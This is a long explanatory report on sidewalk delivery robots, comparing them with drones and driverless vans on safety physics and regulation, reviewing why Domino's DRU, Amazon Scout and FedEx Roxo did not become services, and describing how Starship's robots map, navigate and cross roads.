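# Sidewalk delivery robots as a deployment strategy: simplicity, speed to market and light regulation

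## Sidewalk robots, drones and driverless vans compared

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled machine, usually shaped like a picnic cooler, that carries food, groceries or parcels to customers along sidewalks and across roads at roughly walking to jogging speed. A worker at the shop or restaurant loads the robot, and the customer meets it outside and unlocks it with a phone. Two Skype founders started the best-known maker, Starship Technologies, in Estonia in 2014. Its American competitors include Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, both of Los Angeles. By its own count, Serve had more than 2,000 robots at the end of 2025.

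Sidewalk robots are commonly said to have reached paying customers before delivery drones and driverless vans because they are simpler to build and face fewer rules. This account is about as old as the robots. In December 2016, the month Starship's robots were due in two US cities, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delivery Robots Are Showing Up on City Sidewalks* (2016) treated drones and driverless cars as a designer's vision and sidewalk robots as already here. Starship had by then tested in 58 cities in 16 countries, but tests are weak evidence of arrival, because a machine is in service only when it makes paid deliveries to the public with no attendant walking or riding along.

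### Why the last mile is expensive

Last-mile delivery is the final leg of a delivery, from shop, restaurant or depot to the customer's door. A 2025 study of parcel carriers and large shippers in Europe and North America by the consultancy BCG put that leg at 50% to 60% of total cost. The share is high because drivers deliver so few parcels at each stop. A truck between two depots spreads one driver's wage over a full load, but on a residential street the driver stops to deliver one or two parcels, or none if nobody is home. Delivery firms allow three attempts before they send a parcel back to the seller, according to *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026), a study of misconduct among couriers at a large Indian firm. Hot meals are even less efficient to deliver because a courier usually takes one order from one restaurant to one address.

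Automating delivery is meant to save on wages, which Serve calls the largest cost of delivery. Automation reduces this cost but doesn't eliminate it, since people still load, repair and supervise the machines, as Serve acknowledges. Carriers can also cut the cost of delivering parcels without automation. They told BCG that dropping parcels at lockers and pickup shops costs them 30% to 40% less than going to the door. Lockers are not much use for hot meals, which may be part of why so many robots carry restaurant food.

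Sidewalk robots, drones and driverless road vehicles, which range from narrow pods to full-size vans, could all take over delivery trips. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Tong and Simoni, 2026) gives ground robots a speed of 5 to 10 km/h and a range of 5 to 10 km, against 50 to 100 km/h and 10 to 30 km for drones, though the robots carry heavier loads. At 6 km/h, a robot takes twenty minutes to reach a customer two kilometers away and another twenty to return. Of the three, only a van can serve a whole street in one trip.

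### What each machine must perceive, and how quickly

Sidewalks are in some ways messier to drive on than roads or airspace. Roads have lanes, signals and a code that most drivers follow, while people on sidewalks stop suddenly, turn around, push strollers and walk dogs. Serve says its software has to identify sidewalk surfaces, doorways, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and predict where the moving ones will go. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's co-founder MJ Burk Chun still found Los Angeles sidewalks "even more dynamic than we expected", and that one robot had frozen in front of a pet baby goat. A drone at cruising height meets far fewer obstacles, mainly wires, trees, birds and other aircraft, and its difficult moments come near the ground.

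A sidewalk robot's low speed gives it more time to react to obstacles. Suppose a robot and a van each need half a second to detect an obstacle and begin braking, and then slow at 5 meters per second squared, which is firm braking. At 6 km/h, the robot travels 0.8 m during the half second and another 0.3 m while braking, so it stops in just over a meter. At 40 km/h, the van needs about 18 m. It must therefore reliably recognize a child or a cyclist from much farther away, which requires better sensors and computers. In ASME's *Using Robots to Deliver the Goods*, Ahti Heinla, Starship's chief technology officer, said that a robot at 4 mph can stop "within inches", while a car at 70 mph cannot. His figure for the robot is about right for the braking distance, but it leaves out the longer distance the robot travels before it begins to brake.

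Crossing a road cancels much of this advantage. A robot at 6 km/h takes about seven seconds to cross 12 m of asphalt, and in that time a car at 50 km/h covers 100 m. The robot therefore has to see as far as a car does and judge the speed of what it sees, and its slowness lengthens its exposure. Companies have mostly relied on people to handle the problem. Serve's remote supervisors, for example, can step in at intersections. This is a form of remote assistance, in which a person at a distance watches, advises or drives a robot that cannot proceed alone. Even so, on December 27, 2024, a Serve robot and a Waymo robotaxi collided at a Los Angeles intersection. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo robo-taxi and sidewalk delivery robot collide in Los Angeles* treated the collision mainly as a question of liability.

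Slowness also costs money. Tong and Simoni cite Jennings and Figliozzi's estimate that sidewalk robots spend 30% of their travel time waiting for pedestrians.

### The safe stop

Every automated machine needs a fallback for when a sensor fails or its software cannot interpret a scene. A sidewalk robot can stand still and call for help. Serve's robots have a mechanical brake that stops them if power, electronics or computing fails. A remote supervisor then looks through the cameras, and if the supervisor cannot resolve the problem remotely, a nearby employee fetches the robot.

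Robot companies like to call their machines Level 4, a term from the usual scale of automation, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). This engineering standard has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2 a human drives with assistance. At Level 3 the system drives under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, but only in the places, speeds, weather and traffic it was designed for. Level 5 has no such limit. Serve describes its robots as Level 4, although SAE wrote the scale for motor vehicles on roads. The claim may well be fair, but it is a much smaller achievement on a sidewalk. Level 4 differs from Level 3 in requiring the system to handle failures without a human, and a sidewalk robot can do most of that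 by braking.

Stopping does much less to make a driverless van safe than it does for a sidewalk robot. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) calls the state a van must reach a minimal risk condition, defined as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition permits a stop in the vehicle's current path. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this condition is only the least risky one available at the time and need not be safe. They list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop, from a lost radio link to flash ice. For each, a remote operator has to work out whether the cause has gone, and then whether to leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or let it limp to a better place.

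*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects cases in which driverless cars caused harm by stopping. In 2023 about ten robotaxis halted at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026 a driverless car in Austin stopped in the way of an emergency medical vehicle near the scene of a fatal shooting. These were passenger cars, but a stalled delivery van would also block a lane. To steer to the curb after a part fails, a driverless van needs backup power, computing and steering that a sidewalk robot can do without.

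A drone cannot stop in midair for long because hovering drains the battery, and a drone that loses power comes down on whatever is below. Designers can add spare rotors or a parachute, and operators can plan routes with places to land, but the fallback is always a landing, which someone must prepare for in advance.

### Kinetic energy

Kinetic energy gives a rough measure of how much harm a collision can do. It is half the mass times the square of the speed:

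E = ½mv²

with mass in kilograms, speed in meters per second and energy in joules (J). Take a robot of 35 kg, an illustrative figure, at 6 km/h, or 1.67 m/s. Its energy is ½ × 35 × 1.67², about 49 J. For a falling drone the energy on arrival equals mass times gravity times height if one ignores air resistance, so 10 kg from 45 m gives 10 × 9.81 × 45, about 4,400 J. Real drag would lower that somewhat.

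| Machine | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk robot at walking pace | 35 kg | 6 km/h | 49 J |
| The same robot, driven faster | 35 kg | 18 km/h | 440 J |
| Drone after a 45 m fall | 10 kg | 107 km/h | 4,400 J |
| Van in city traffic | 1,200 kg | 40 km/h | 74,000 J |

The van carries about 1,500 times the kinetic energy of the slow robot. The 18 km/h in the second row is the top speed that Serve gives for its third-generation robots. Tripling the speed multiplies the energy by nine, so a company that speeds up its fleet to shorten delivery times reduces the safety margin that justified putting the robots on the sidewalk.

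Serve uses the same physics in its annual report to argue that replacing car trips with robot trips should save lives, because cars carry more energy than robots. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, counts every robot trip as one less car trip. That is true only if the order would otherwise have gone by car, rather than by bicycle, for example.

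The joule figures also describe only a single impact. They don't measure how often a machine comes close to people, and a sidewalk robot spends nearly its whole journey among them. A robot standing still has no kinetic energy, yet someone can trip over it, and it can block the only stretch of sidewalk wide enough for a wheelchair. In September 2025 a Serve robot collided with a man with cerebral palsy in West Hollywood, and within days another Serve robot got in the way of a fire truck on a call, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). An ambulance carrying a patient hit a Coco robot in the same part of Los Angeles. Nobody was hurt, but a second ambulance had to finish the trip, according to CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported*. A sidewalk robot that makes a safe stop in a crossing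 therefore creates the same problem as a van that does so, and the robot is harder to see.

### Whose permission

Regulatory exposure covers how many approvals a machine needs before and during operation, how hard they are to get, and who can withdraw them. National aviation authorities regulate drones and control flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, which nearly all useful drone delivery requires. Road vehicles are subject to vehicle safety rules and to whoever governs driverless traffic. Kröger and Brettin contrast Europe, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle in advance, with the United States, where manufacturers assess their own automated driving systems.

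The United States has no comparable national regulator for sidewalks. Serve maintains that robots may use most American sidewalks "by default" and that more than 25 states explicitly allow them. This is the company's reading of the law, and such a default often means only that no rule exists, so local governments can add one. Chicago's pilot program, under which Coco and Serve run about 100 robots, will lapse after May 2027 unless the City Council acts. Sidewalk robots need fewer approvals than drones, but a company operating in twenty cities may have to keep twenty city councils satisfied. Serve lists changing rules on personal delivery devices, the legal category for its robots, among the risks to its business.

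### The strategy in its strongest form

Brad Templeton, an adviser to Starship, set out most of the argument in Robohub's *Delivery robots from Starship Technologies* (2015). Groceries are not urgent, so a robot carrying them can take the safest route instead of the shortest, and it can stop whenever something looks odd and wait for a remote operator to resolve it. The robot is light and slow enough that a collision should not injure anyone, and it needs no airbags.

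The argument is that by accepting a narrow range of operating conditions, a company limits the harm its robots' errors can do, so it can release software that still makes them. It needs few approvals, so it can release early. The deployed robots then meet situations that no engineer would have thought to simulate, such as baby goats, and these encounters become training data. In the meantime, people assist the robots remotely when the software falls short. Serve says a robot that never needs human help takes substantially more time and capital to develop than one that occasionally does. As the software improves, the robots need less help, so one supervisor can watch more of them and each delivery costs less. The company can then expand the range of conditions while developers of vans and drones are still seeking permission to begin.

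The argument that sidewalk robots reached the market first because they are simple and lightly regulated is a good one, but several kinds of evidence could weaken it. If drones or driverless vans entered service at about the same time and in similar numbers, the robots would not have come first. If well-funded companies built slow, light robots on the same principles and never got them into service, simplicity would not be enough to explain the robots' success, and customers, costs or management would have to be part of the explanation. The legal part of the argument would be weaker if robots flourished in places that had passed no law to admit them, or stalled in places that had.

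Launching early could also bring little benefit. S&P Global (2026) put Serve's 2025 revenue at $2.7 million, very small for a company that ended the year with 2,000 robots, even considering that it had built most of them recently. Analysts expected $26 million in 2026. If revenue per robot stayed low, or if the robots still needed as much remote assistance after collecting more data, the early launch would not have produced a viable business. Cities withdrawing permission as fleets grew would most weaken the case for the strategy, because that would mean the rules were light only while there were few robots.

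## Why Domino's DRU, Amazon Scout and FedEx Roxo did not become services

Three large companies developed sidewalk robots and then gave them up. Domino's Pizza Enterprises, the Australian company that ran Domino's stores in seven countries, showed its DRU (Domino's Robotic Unit) in March 2016. Amazon began trials of Scout in January 2019, and FedEx unveiled Roxo a month later. All three companies had money and were able to test their robots on public streets, yet there is no sign that any of the robots went into service.

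DRU and Roxo each weighed about 200 kg and could move faster than a jogger, so their failure is weak evidence against the argument that slow, light machines reach customers first. Scout's failure is harder to reconcile with that argument, because Scout was small and moved at walking pace.

| | DRU | Scout | Roxo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public showing | March 2016 | January 2019 | February 2019 |
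| Size | About 190 kg | A small cooler on six wheels | About 204 kg |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | Walking pace | About 16 km/h |
| Test sites | Restricted streets in Queensland | Suburbs in four US states | Four US cities and Dubai |
| Permission | Special state permit | State and local rules | State laws and city permissions |
| Paid service without an attendant | None on record | None | None |
| End | Last reported tests in 2016 | Field tests ended October 2022 | October 2022 |

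### What Domino's showed in Brisbane

Domino's unveiled DRU in Brisbane on March 17, 2016. Its partner, an Australian firm known both as Marathon Robotics and as Marathon Targets, made robotic targets for live-fire army training. The companies spent about eight months refitting one of these machines to deliver pizza, according to Lifehacker Australia, which valued it at $30,000. The idea may have started as a joke. iTnews' *Domino's unveils pizza delivery robot* traced it to an April Fool's post that Domino's UK had published a year earlier.

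DRU had four wheels and stood a little under a meter tall with its lid closed. It detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, and with short-range sensors like those on a robot vacuum cleaner. GPS and Google Maps supplied the route. One compartment kept pizzas hot and another kept drinks cold. Customers came to the curb and entered a code to open them. The battery lasted 20 km, and Domino's usually delivered within 3 to 5 km of a store.

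Domino's announced a robot that would travel alone at 20 km/h, but its trials were much more modest. Under a special permit from Queensland's transport department, DRU made some customer deliveries on restricted streets. It traveled on the sidewalk at "safe walking speed", iTnews reported, because the rules kept it off the road. It also ran in what Domino's called semi-autonomous mode, which the company attributed to the law in a statement carried by Electronics Online's *Delivering the future* (2016).

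Press coverage tended to overstate what DRU could do. Lifehacker Australia called it "fully autonomous" in the same article that described its semi-autonomous trials. Crowe (2016), in *Domino's DRU Pizza Delivery Robot Debuts in New Zealand*, reported the 20 km battery range as a delivery radius of 12.5 miles, a distance that would have left the robot with no charge for the return trip.

Don Meij, the chief executive of Domino's Pizza Enterprises, told Lifehacker Australia that some of the AI "still has to lift". He said DRU lacked information about the size of its upper part, which could cause trouble when it turned on the spot. Without a reliable model of its own outline, a robot cannot determine whether it fits through a gap. Meij expected DRU to appear in stores within six months and on the streets in about two years, by which time he thought state governments would have accepted the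 robots.

DRU was still on trial six months later, in September 2016, when a Domino's spokesperson told Fortune that it "is not yet in a fully autonomous state" (Addady, 2016, *Domino’s Is Now Testing Its Self-Driving Vehicle*). In March the company had said DRU was semi-autonomous because of the law. The September remark reads more like an admission that the machine itself was not ready, which fits what Meij had conceded at the launch. Changing the road rules would not have let DRU travel alone unless it was capable of doing so.

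### Twenty kilometers an hour on a sidewalk

At its top speed of 20 km/h, DRU would have carried about 2,900 J of kinetic energy, some 60 times the 49 J of a 35 kg robot at 6 km/h. The difference in speed accounts for a factor of (20/6)², or about 11, and DRU was also more than five times as heavy.

DRU would also have needed more room to stop. The table uses the half-second delay and firm braking from the earlier comparison with a van, and adds gentler braking at 2 meters per second squared, which would disturb a stack of pizzas less.

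| DRU, 190 kg | At 6 km/h | At 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 260 J | 2,900 J |
| Distance before braking starts | 0.8 m | 2.8 m |
| Total stopping distance, firm braking | 1.1 m | 5.9 m |
| Total stopping distance, gentle braking | 1.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Time to a customer 3 km away | 30 min | 9 min |

The sensors must see farther than these distances because people and bicycles move too. If a cyclist approaches at 20 km/h, a robot moving at walking pace must detect the bicycle from about 6 m away to stop before they meet, even with firm braking. A robot moving at 20 km/h needs about 15 m. Lidar can easily see that far along an empty path, but not through a hedge. If a child steps out of a gateway three meters ahead, DRU can stop in time at walking pace but not at 20 km/h, however good its sensors are.

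A fast robot therefore needs a path with long sightlines and few gateways, such as a bike path or the edge of a road. Domino's listed bike paths and trails among the places DRU could use, but most customers live on ordinary streets, where DRU could not legally use the road and had to move slowly on the sidewalk to be safe. At that pace, it would take 50 minutes to reach a customer 5 km from the store, which was too slow to cover Domino's delivery area.

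Meij defended the robot on safety grounds, saying that Domino's was using one-and-a-half-tonne vehicles "to deliver a few hundred grams of pizza." His argument holds for cars, but Domino's also delivered by electric bike, and a bike with its rider weighs perhaps 100 kg, about half as much as DRU.

### Drones, Starship's robots and a driverless car

By the following March, Domino's had moved the name DRU to software. *Domino's new weapon in pizza wars* (Mitchell, 2017) described DRU Assist, a voice assistant that took orders, and DRU Manager, which planned staff rosters and stock. Asked what robots and drones would cost store owners, Meij said that "the economic model is yet to be developed". Store owners, who paid for most of the company's technology through royalties and fees, would have been free to decline the robots.

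Four weeks later Domino's agreed with Starship to deliver pizzas with Starship's robots in selected German and Dutch cities. Starship Technologies (2017) now described DRU as an initiative covering robots and drones in general. Kahn (2017), in *Domino's rolls out robots to deliver pizzas in Europe*, dated Domino's own ground tests to 2016. Domino's does not seem to have announced an end to the original robot. Work on it probably stopped between September 2016 and March 2017, and there is no evidence that it ever carried regular orders.

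Starship's robot was much simpler than DRU. It had a top speed of 4 mph (6.4 km/h), carried up to 20 pounds (9 kg), or as many as eight pizzas depending on their size, and served only customers within a mile of the store, about 15 minutes away. Domino's still faced other obstacles. The start in Hamburg waited on local authorities, according to The Local's *Domino’s Pizza to start robot delivery in Germany* (2017), and Abramson's *Robots Delivering Domino’s Pizza Are Coming to Europe* (2017) reported that a person would accompany the robot. There is little sign that the pilot became a permanent service.

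Domino's was also pursuing drones at the time. On November 16, 2016, a drone from the company Flirtey carried two pizzas to a customer north of Auckland in what Domino's called the first commercial food delivery by drone, according to Scoop's *Pizza-by-drone a reality with world-first NZ delivery* (2016). The next step was a drone strong enough for three or four pizzas and some soft drinks, Mitchell reported. The original drone was in an Auckland museum by the time DroneDJ's *Domino’s is reviving its pizza drone delivery plans* (2022) covered a second attempt.

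Flirtey, by then renamed SkyDrop, later won approval from New Zealand's aviation authority, including for some flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, according to NZ Herald's *SkyDrop gets CAA approval for drone deliveries in NZ*. Such permission is very hard to get, but Domino's then ran only a twelve-day trial of drone delivery in the town of Huntly, from July 10 to 21, 2023, according to *Domino’s Drone Delivery FAQs* (2023).

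The American Domino's, a separate company that owns the brand, announced road deliveries by Nuro, a maker of small driverless vehicles, in 2019 and began them two years later (Morris, 2021, *Domino's is now using robots to deliver pizzas*). They ran from one Houston store, for selected customers on certain days (Domino's, 2021, *Domino's Tests Autonomous Delivery with Nuro in Houston*). Within about five years, the two companies had tried sidewalk, air and road delivery, starting each time with a trial. Pizza stores were evidently willing to experiment, so DRU did not fail for lack of an interested customer.

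### Amazon Scout

Scout came closest to Starship's approach. Amazon had bought a small robotics company, Dispatch, to help develop it. Scout was a six-wheeled electric box that rolled along suburban sidewalks at walking pace. Six of them began delivering small packages in Snohomish County, near Seattle, on weekdays and in daylight. Amazon extended the trials to Irvine, California, then to Atlanta and Franklin, Tennessee. An employee walked with each robot throughout nearly four years of tests, which may be partly because some places restricted fully automated devices in public.

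In October 2022 Amazon ended Scout's field tests. Bloomberg's *Amazon Abandons Autonomous Home-Delivery Robot in Latest Cut* (2022), citing one anonymous source, reported that about 400 people had been working on the project. Amazon's spokesperson said customer feedback had revealed "aspects of the program that weren't meeting customers' needs". The company described the change as a reorientation and kept a small team working on the idea. In January 2023 a former Scout engineer wrote on LinkedIn that Amazon had canceled the project.

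Amazon did not say which needs it meant, but one plausible candidate is receiving a package while away from home. Scout stopped at the front door and opened its lid for the customer to take the package out, so somebody had to be there. People waiting for dinner are home anyway, but people who order batteries or socks often expect to find the package on the porch after work, and a driver can leave it there in a few seconds. Scout also could not spread the cost of a trip over many parcels, as a van does. It would have made more sense for delivering hot food, which Amazon did not use it for.

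A second possible explanation is that Amazon ended Scout to save money, perhaps before the experiment had time to work. Scout was expensive, Amazon's sales growth was slowing, and Bloomberg had reported the end of Amazon Glow, a video-calling device for children, in the same week. But Amazon had held meet-and-greets in test neighborhoods only a few months earlier, and after nearly four years the robots still had human minders. If Scout had been close to running unattended, a chief executive who was cutting costs would have had a reason to keep it.

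### FedEx Roxo

FedEx instead built a more capable robot, Roxo (first called the SameDay Bot), with DEKA, the research company of Segway inventor Dean Kamen. Roxo used the base of DEKA's iBOT, an electric wheelchair that climbs steps, so it could climb curbs and porch stairs and deliver to the door. This would have helped customers with limited mobility. According to FedEx, Roxo carried 100 pounds (45 kg) and worked within three to five miles of a shop, and remote operators could take control through its cameras.

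This ability made Roxo heavy, because a wheelchair base has to carry an adult. The robot weighed 450 pounds (204 kg) before loading. At its usual quoted top speed of 10 mph, it had about 2,000 J of kinetic energy. Plano Magazine's *FedEx Office Unveils Automated Delivery Vehicle* gave speeds of up to 15 mph, which would more than double that energy. DEKA reported that the base had logged 10 million hours of real-world use. This showed that the motors and wheels were reliable, but it did not test the self-driving software, because a wheelchair's rider does the steering.

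FedEx had many places to test Roxo. By about 2021 it could list eleven states whose laws allowed such robots, including Tennessee and Texas, where it ran trials in Memphis, Plano and Frisco. New Hampshire was not on the list, so Manchester suspended its ban on driving on sidewalks, according to Govlaunch's *Manchester, NH conducted a FedEx SameDay Delivery Bot pilot program*. Cities could still set terms or refuse. Memphis and FedEx agreed on routes and safety requirements in advance, while New York ordered the robots off its streets, according to Govlaunch's *Manchester, NH partners with FedEx to test AI delivery bot*. Roxo also appeared in Dubai in October 2019.

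FedEx had a harder time settling what the service would be. In a policy sheet, it said it wanted Roxo to make local deliveries that its own drivers generally did not make, so the robot would bring in new business instead of replacing existing work (FedEx, 2021). It noted that more than 60% of merchants' customers live within three miles of a store, and suggested auto parts, pizza, groceries and home improvement products as possible cargo. Two years after the launch, when Roxo was on its third prototype, FedEx still answered the question of how a customer would pay by saying that "service features are still being developed".

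FedEx ended Roxo in the same week that Amazon stopped testing Scout. *FedEx Shuts Down Roxo Same Day Delivery Service* (Contreras, 2022) quotes an internal memo, according to which Roxo "did not meet necessary near-term value requirements" for DRIVE, a company-wide reorganization. Neither company blamed regulators, although that would have been less embarrassing than admitting that customers or managers saw too little value in the robots. Their stated reasons are brief and carefully worded, but they suggest that regulatory permission was not the main obstacle.

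The shared timing suggests that the economy also played a part. Contreras notes that Starship, too, had cut 11% of its staff that June. Starship kept operating, perhaps partly because it had no other business to fall back on, whereas Amazon and FedEx could close a robot program and go on delivering parcels by van.

### Orders, attendants and costs

A delivery robot needs enough customers within reach as well as a permit to travel to them. A Domino's store has unusually many. Domino's Pizza Enterprises claimed hundreds of thousands of deliveries a day from just over 2,000 stores, which implies at least 100 per store. If a store delivers within 4 km and its customers are evenly spread, about 16% of them live within a mile, which gives 16 orders a day out of 100. Most orders arrive around dinnertime, when a robot that takes half an hour per round trip can deliver only two an hour. For the rest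 of the day it has little to do. Roxo started in a worse position because FedEx had no shops whose orders it could count on and would have had to sign up retailers one neighborhood at a time.

A delivery robot saves no labor while an employee has to walk with it. Walking a robot to a customer a mile away and back takes the employee more than half an hour, while a courier on an electric bike at 20 km/h covers the same distance in about ten minutes. Companies accept this during trials because they expect to remove the attendant later. Amazon made trial deliveries for almost four years without reaching that stage.

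Savings on deliveries also have to cover the cost of development. Suppose each of Scout's 400 staff cost Amazon $150,000 a year and each robot delivery saved $5 (both figures are guesses). Amazon would have needed 12 million robot deliveries a year to pay for the team alone, or about 3,300 robots making ten deliveries a day, and it had started with six robots. A company can justify operating that far below break-even for a while if it sees a way to get there. Domino's still had no settled cost per order for DRU in 2017, and the project never got far enough for the company to find out whether it could break even.

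Pizza chains no longer need to pay to develop their own delivery robots. In August 2026, Little Caesars began using Coco's robots in Los Angeles, Chicago and Miami, with San Jose to follow (*Little Caesars partners with Coco Robotics for autonomous delivery rollout*, Pizza Marketplace, 2026). Customers order through DoorDash or Uber Eats as usual, and Coco may make the delivery, with no extra steps for the store's staff (*Little Caesars Rolls Out Autonomous Robot Deliveries with Coco Robotics*, DBusiness). Coco can also use its robots for other restaurants' orders when there are no pizzas to deliver.

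## How a Starship robot works

Starship, like Coco, runs its own robots and delivers for shops, restaurants and apps. It has published a good deal about how they work, in patents, help pages and articles by its engineers. Patents record what a company wants to protect, so the robots on the street may differ in detail from those the patents describe.

To deliver groceries to a house 2 km from the shop, a Starship robot drives for about twenty minutes after a worker loads the bags and closes the lid. It travels along crowded sidewalks and crosses perhaps ten roads and driveways.

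### The machine

Motors drive all six of the robot's wheels. It steers by running the wheels on one side faster than those on the other, so it can turn on the spot but cannot move sideways, as Loomets (2023) explains in *Motion and Path Planning for a Differential Drive Robot*, a master's thesis written with Starship.

| Part | Published figure | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 20 to 36 kg empty | Carries up to 10 kg, about three bags of groceries |
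| Top speed | 6.4 km/h | Keeps pace with a brisk walker |
| Wheels | Six | Climb curbs, turn on the spot |
| Battery | More than 18 hours per charge | Lasts a working day |
| Cameras | 10 to 12 | Locate the robot; recognize people, vehicles and signals |
| Radar | 4 units in a patent's example | Measures how fast vehicles approach |
| Time-of-flight cameras | Number not given | Measure distance by timing reflected light |
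| Ultrasonic sensors | Number not given | Detect obstacles close by |
| Flag, lights, loudspeaker | One flag | Make a low machine easier to notice |

Published figures for the robot's mass differ. Starship Technologies' *Are Starship robots safe for pedestrians?* gives about 80 pounds (36 kg) without cargo, while a University of New Mexico help page, *How do robots know where they're going?*, gives 45 pounds (20 kg). The two pages may describe different models. Even the heavier robot has only about 57 J of kinetic energy at full speed.

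The robots can use small batteries because deliveries take little energy. A delivery typically uses less energy than boiling a kettle, according to Chris Smith, Starship's head of hardware engineering, in Pulse 2.0's *Starship*. Boiling a liter of water takes about 0.1 kWh. The robots now recharge automatically and stay outdoors, so Starship can serve towns where it has no staff.

The main thing the robot lacks, compared with most driverless cars, is lidar, the laser-based sensor that DRU carried. In *How neural networks help delivery robots navigate*, Starship engineer Tanel Pärnamaa (2018) wrote that lidar would make the robot's surroundings "much easier" to understand, but Starship left it out because customers would have to pay for it. Starship also couldn't fit the most powerful graphics processors on a cheap, battery-powered robot.

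Starship's explanation for not using lidar had changed by 2025. Ahti Heinla, its co-founder and now chief executive, argued that lidar suits cars because it detects objects far ahead, whereas a sidewalk robot needs to detect the curbs and feet right in front of it, and lidar's vertical field of view is too narrow for that. He would use a lidar with the right specifications, according to TBPN Digest's *Starship's Ahti Heinla* (2025), a summary of an interview. The argument is good for sidewalks but weaker for road crossings, where the robot needs to detect objects far ahead and must rely on cameras and radar.

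### Maps and position

Before Starship opens in a new area, it maps the sidewalks and the places where robots may cross. It starts with satellite images, and a routing algorithm then looks for short, safe paths. Heinla told Digital Trends that existing maps were of little use because "they are made for humans". Those maps leave out what any pedestrian knows, such as which part of a street to walk on.

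Starship's map has to be much more detailed than a street map. The company's 2024 patent on road crossing, *Methods, devices and systems for facilitating operations of mobile robots*, lists road widths, numbers of lanes, median strips, crosswalk markings and the two ends of each crossing. The map also stores visual landmarks, mostly straight lines such as the edges of buildings and curbs. The robot extracts similar lines from its camera images and matches them to those in the map to work out its position.

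This method's typical error is less than 10 cm, according to the patent. Heinla claims about an inch in Koetsier's *Here's the biggest robot delivery company you've never heard of*, an interview from around the time of the company's October 2025 funding round. He said that GPS locates the robot only roughly. An error of a few meters hardly matters to a person following a phone, but it could put a robot in the road. On Starship's map of Tallinn, 94% of sidewalks are between 1 and 3 meters wide, and most are between 1.5 and 2 meters, according to Loomets.

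The map simplifies the software's task because the robot can compare what its sensors detect with what should be there. It also limits the robot to places that Starship has surveyed, whereas a bicycle courier can start work in a new town the same day. Someone also has to update the map when a street changes.

### Along the sidewalk

Starship's 2024 patent describes dividing computing tasks between a server and the robot according to urgency. The server can choose the overall route, since a one-second delay does no harm. The robot's own computer avoids collisions and handles road crossings.

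In his thesis, Loomets proposed a method for planning the next few seconds of driving. His software simulates many short paths 10 to 50 times a second, looking one to five seconds ahead. It assigns each path a cost in dollars that covers wear on the robot, the time it is busy, jerky movements that would confuse pedestrians, straying from the expected side of the sidewalk, and the risk of driving off the edge. The robot takes the first steps of the cheapest path and then plans again.

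He compared the software with Starship's existing planner in simulations of five awkward sidewalk shapes, including a sharp turn and a wide path that suddenly narrows. One aim was to handle situations that had previously required remote help. In 2023, five years after Starship began commercial deliveries, its robots could still need that help at ordinary corners.

The software must recognize people before it can avoid them. A neural network draws a box around each object it finds in the camera images and gives it a label such as "pedestrian" or "car". Pärnamaa described the odd questions this raises, such as whether to count a car reflected in a shop window or a person on a poster, and whether a trailer loaded with cars is one object or several. Engineers also have to search for rare examples, such as skaters, because a random sample of street images contains almost none.

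The network also had to be very efficient, because the robot's own processor is much weaker than a consumer graphics card. Pärnamaa reported that the network processed more than 2,000 full panoramas a second on such a card, while the published real-time systems he cited processed about 100 single images.

Once the software recognizes an obstacle, the driving rules are simple. The robot slows down when something is beside it and stops when something is in front. Starship Technologies' *Robots 'in the wild'* (2022) says that if a sidewalk is too narrow for two to pass, the robot reverses out of the way. Because the robot can also just stand still, this part of the engineering is much simpler than for a car.

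### Choosing a gap in the traffic

The robot loses this advantage when it has to cross a road. Robotics researchers treat street crossing as a hard problem, and a German project described in DFG's *Autonomous Street Crossing with City Navigation Robots* chose it as the benchmark for its methods.

Suppose the robot has to cross a two-lane road 7 m wide. At 6 km/h, or 1.67 m/s, it needs 7 ÷ 1.67 = 4.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 m/s and covers 13.9 × 4.2 = 58 m in that time. The robot must therefore be able to detect cars at least 58 m away in both directions before it sets off. Wider roads and faster cars increase this distance.

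| Road to cross | Time at 6 km/h | Car at 30 km/h | Car at 50 km/h | Car at 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, 3.5 m | 2.1 s | 18 m | 29 m | 41 m |
| Two lanes, 7 m | 4.2 s | 35 m | 58 m | 82 m |
| Four lanes, 14 m | 8.4 s | 70 m | 117 m | 163 m |

These are minimums, because the back of the robot also has to clear the road and the software needs some margin for error. If the robot is 0.7 m long and the margin is one second, the two-lane crossing takes 5.6 seconds and the distance at 50 km/h rises to 78 m.

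Starship's sensors can detect moving objects up to 90 m away, according to Starship Technologies' *Robots and road users* (2022). That is just enough for the two-lane road at 50 km/h, but not for four lanes at the same speed unless there is a median strip to wait on, a traffic signal, or drivers willing to slow down. The 90 m range assumes a clear view, which parked cars can block because the robot's cameras sit well below their windows. The 2024 patent also covers a radar unit fixed beside the crossing that would send its readings to the robot.

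After detecting a car, the robot also needs to know its distance and speed. A single camera gives the car's direction but not its distance. A fast-moving object is almost certainly on a road, so the software can use its map to find where the line of sight meets one. If the line crosses two roads, the car has two possible positions, each implying a different speed. The software can rule out an implausible speed, such as 150 km/h in a city, or use radar to choose between the positions.

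Radar measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the signal that bounces back. *Mobile robot having collision avoidance system for crossing a road*, a Starship patent application (Korjus, Heinla and Reinpõld, 2023), gives an example in which the radar's reliable range is about 50 m. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, less time than the robot needs to cross two lanes. The cameras can see several hundred meters down a straight road, so in that design they have to make the first decision on whether to cross, and the radar checks it once the robot is moving.

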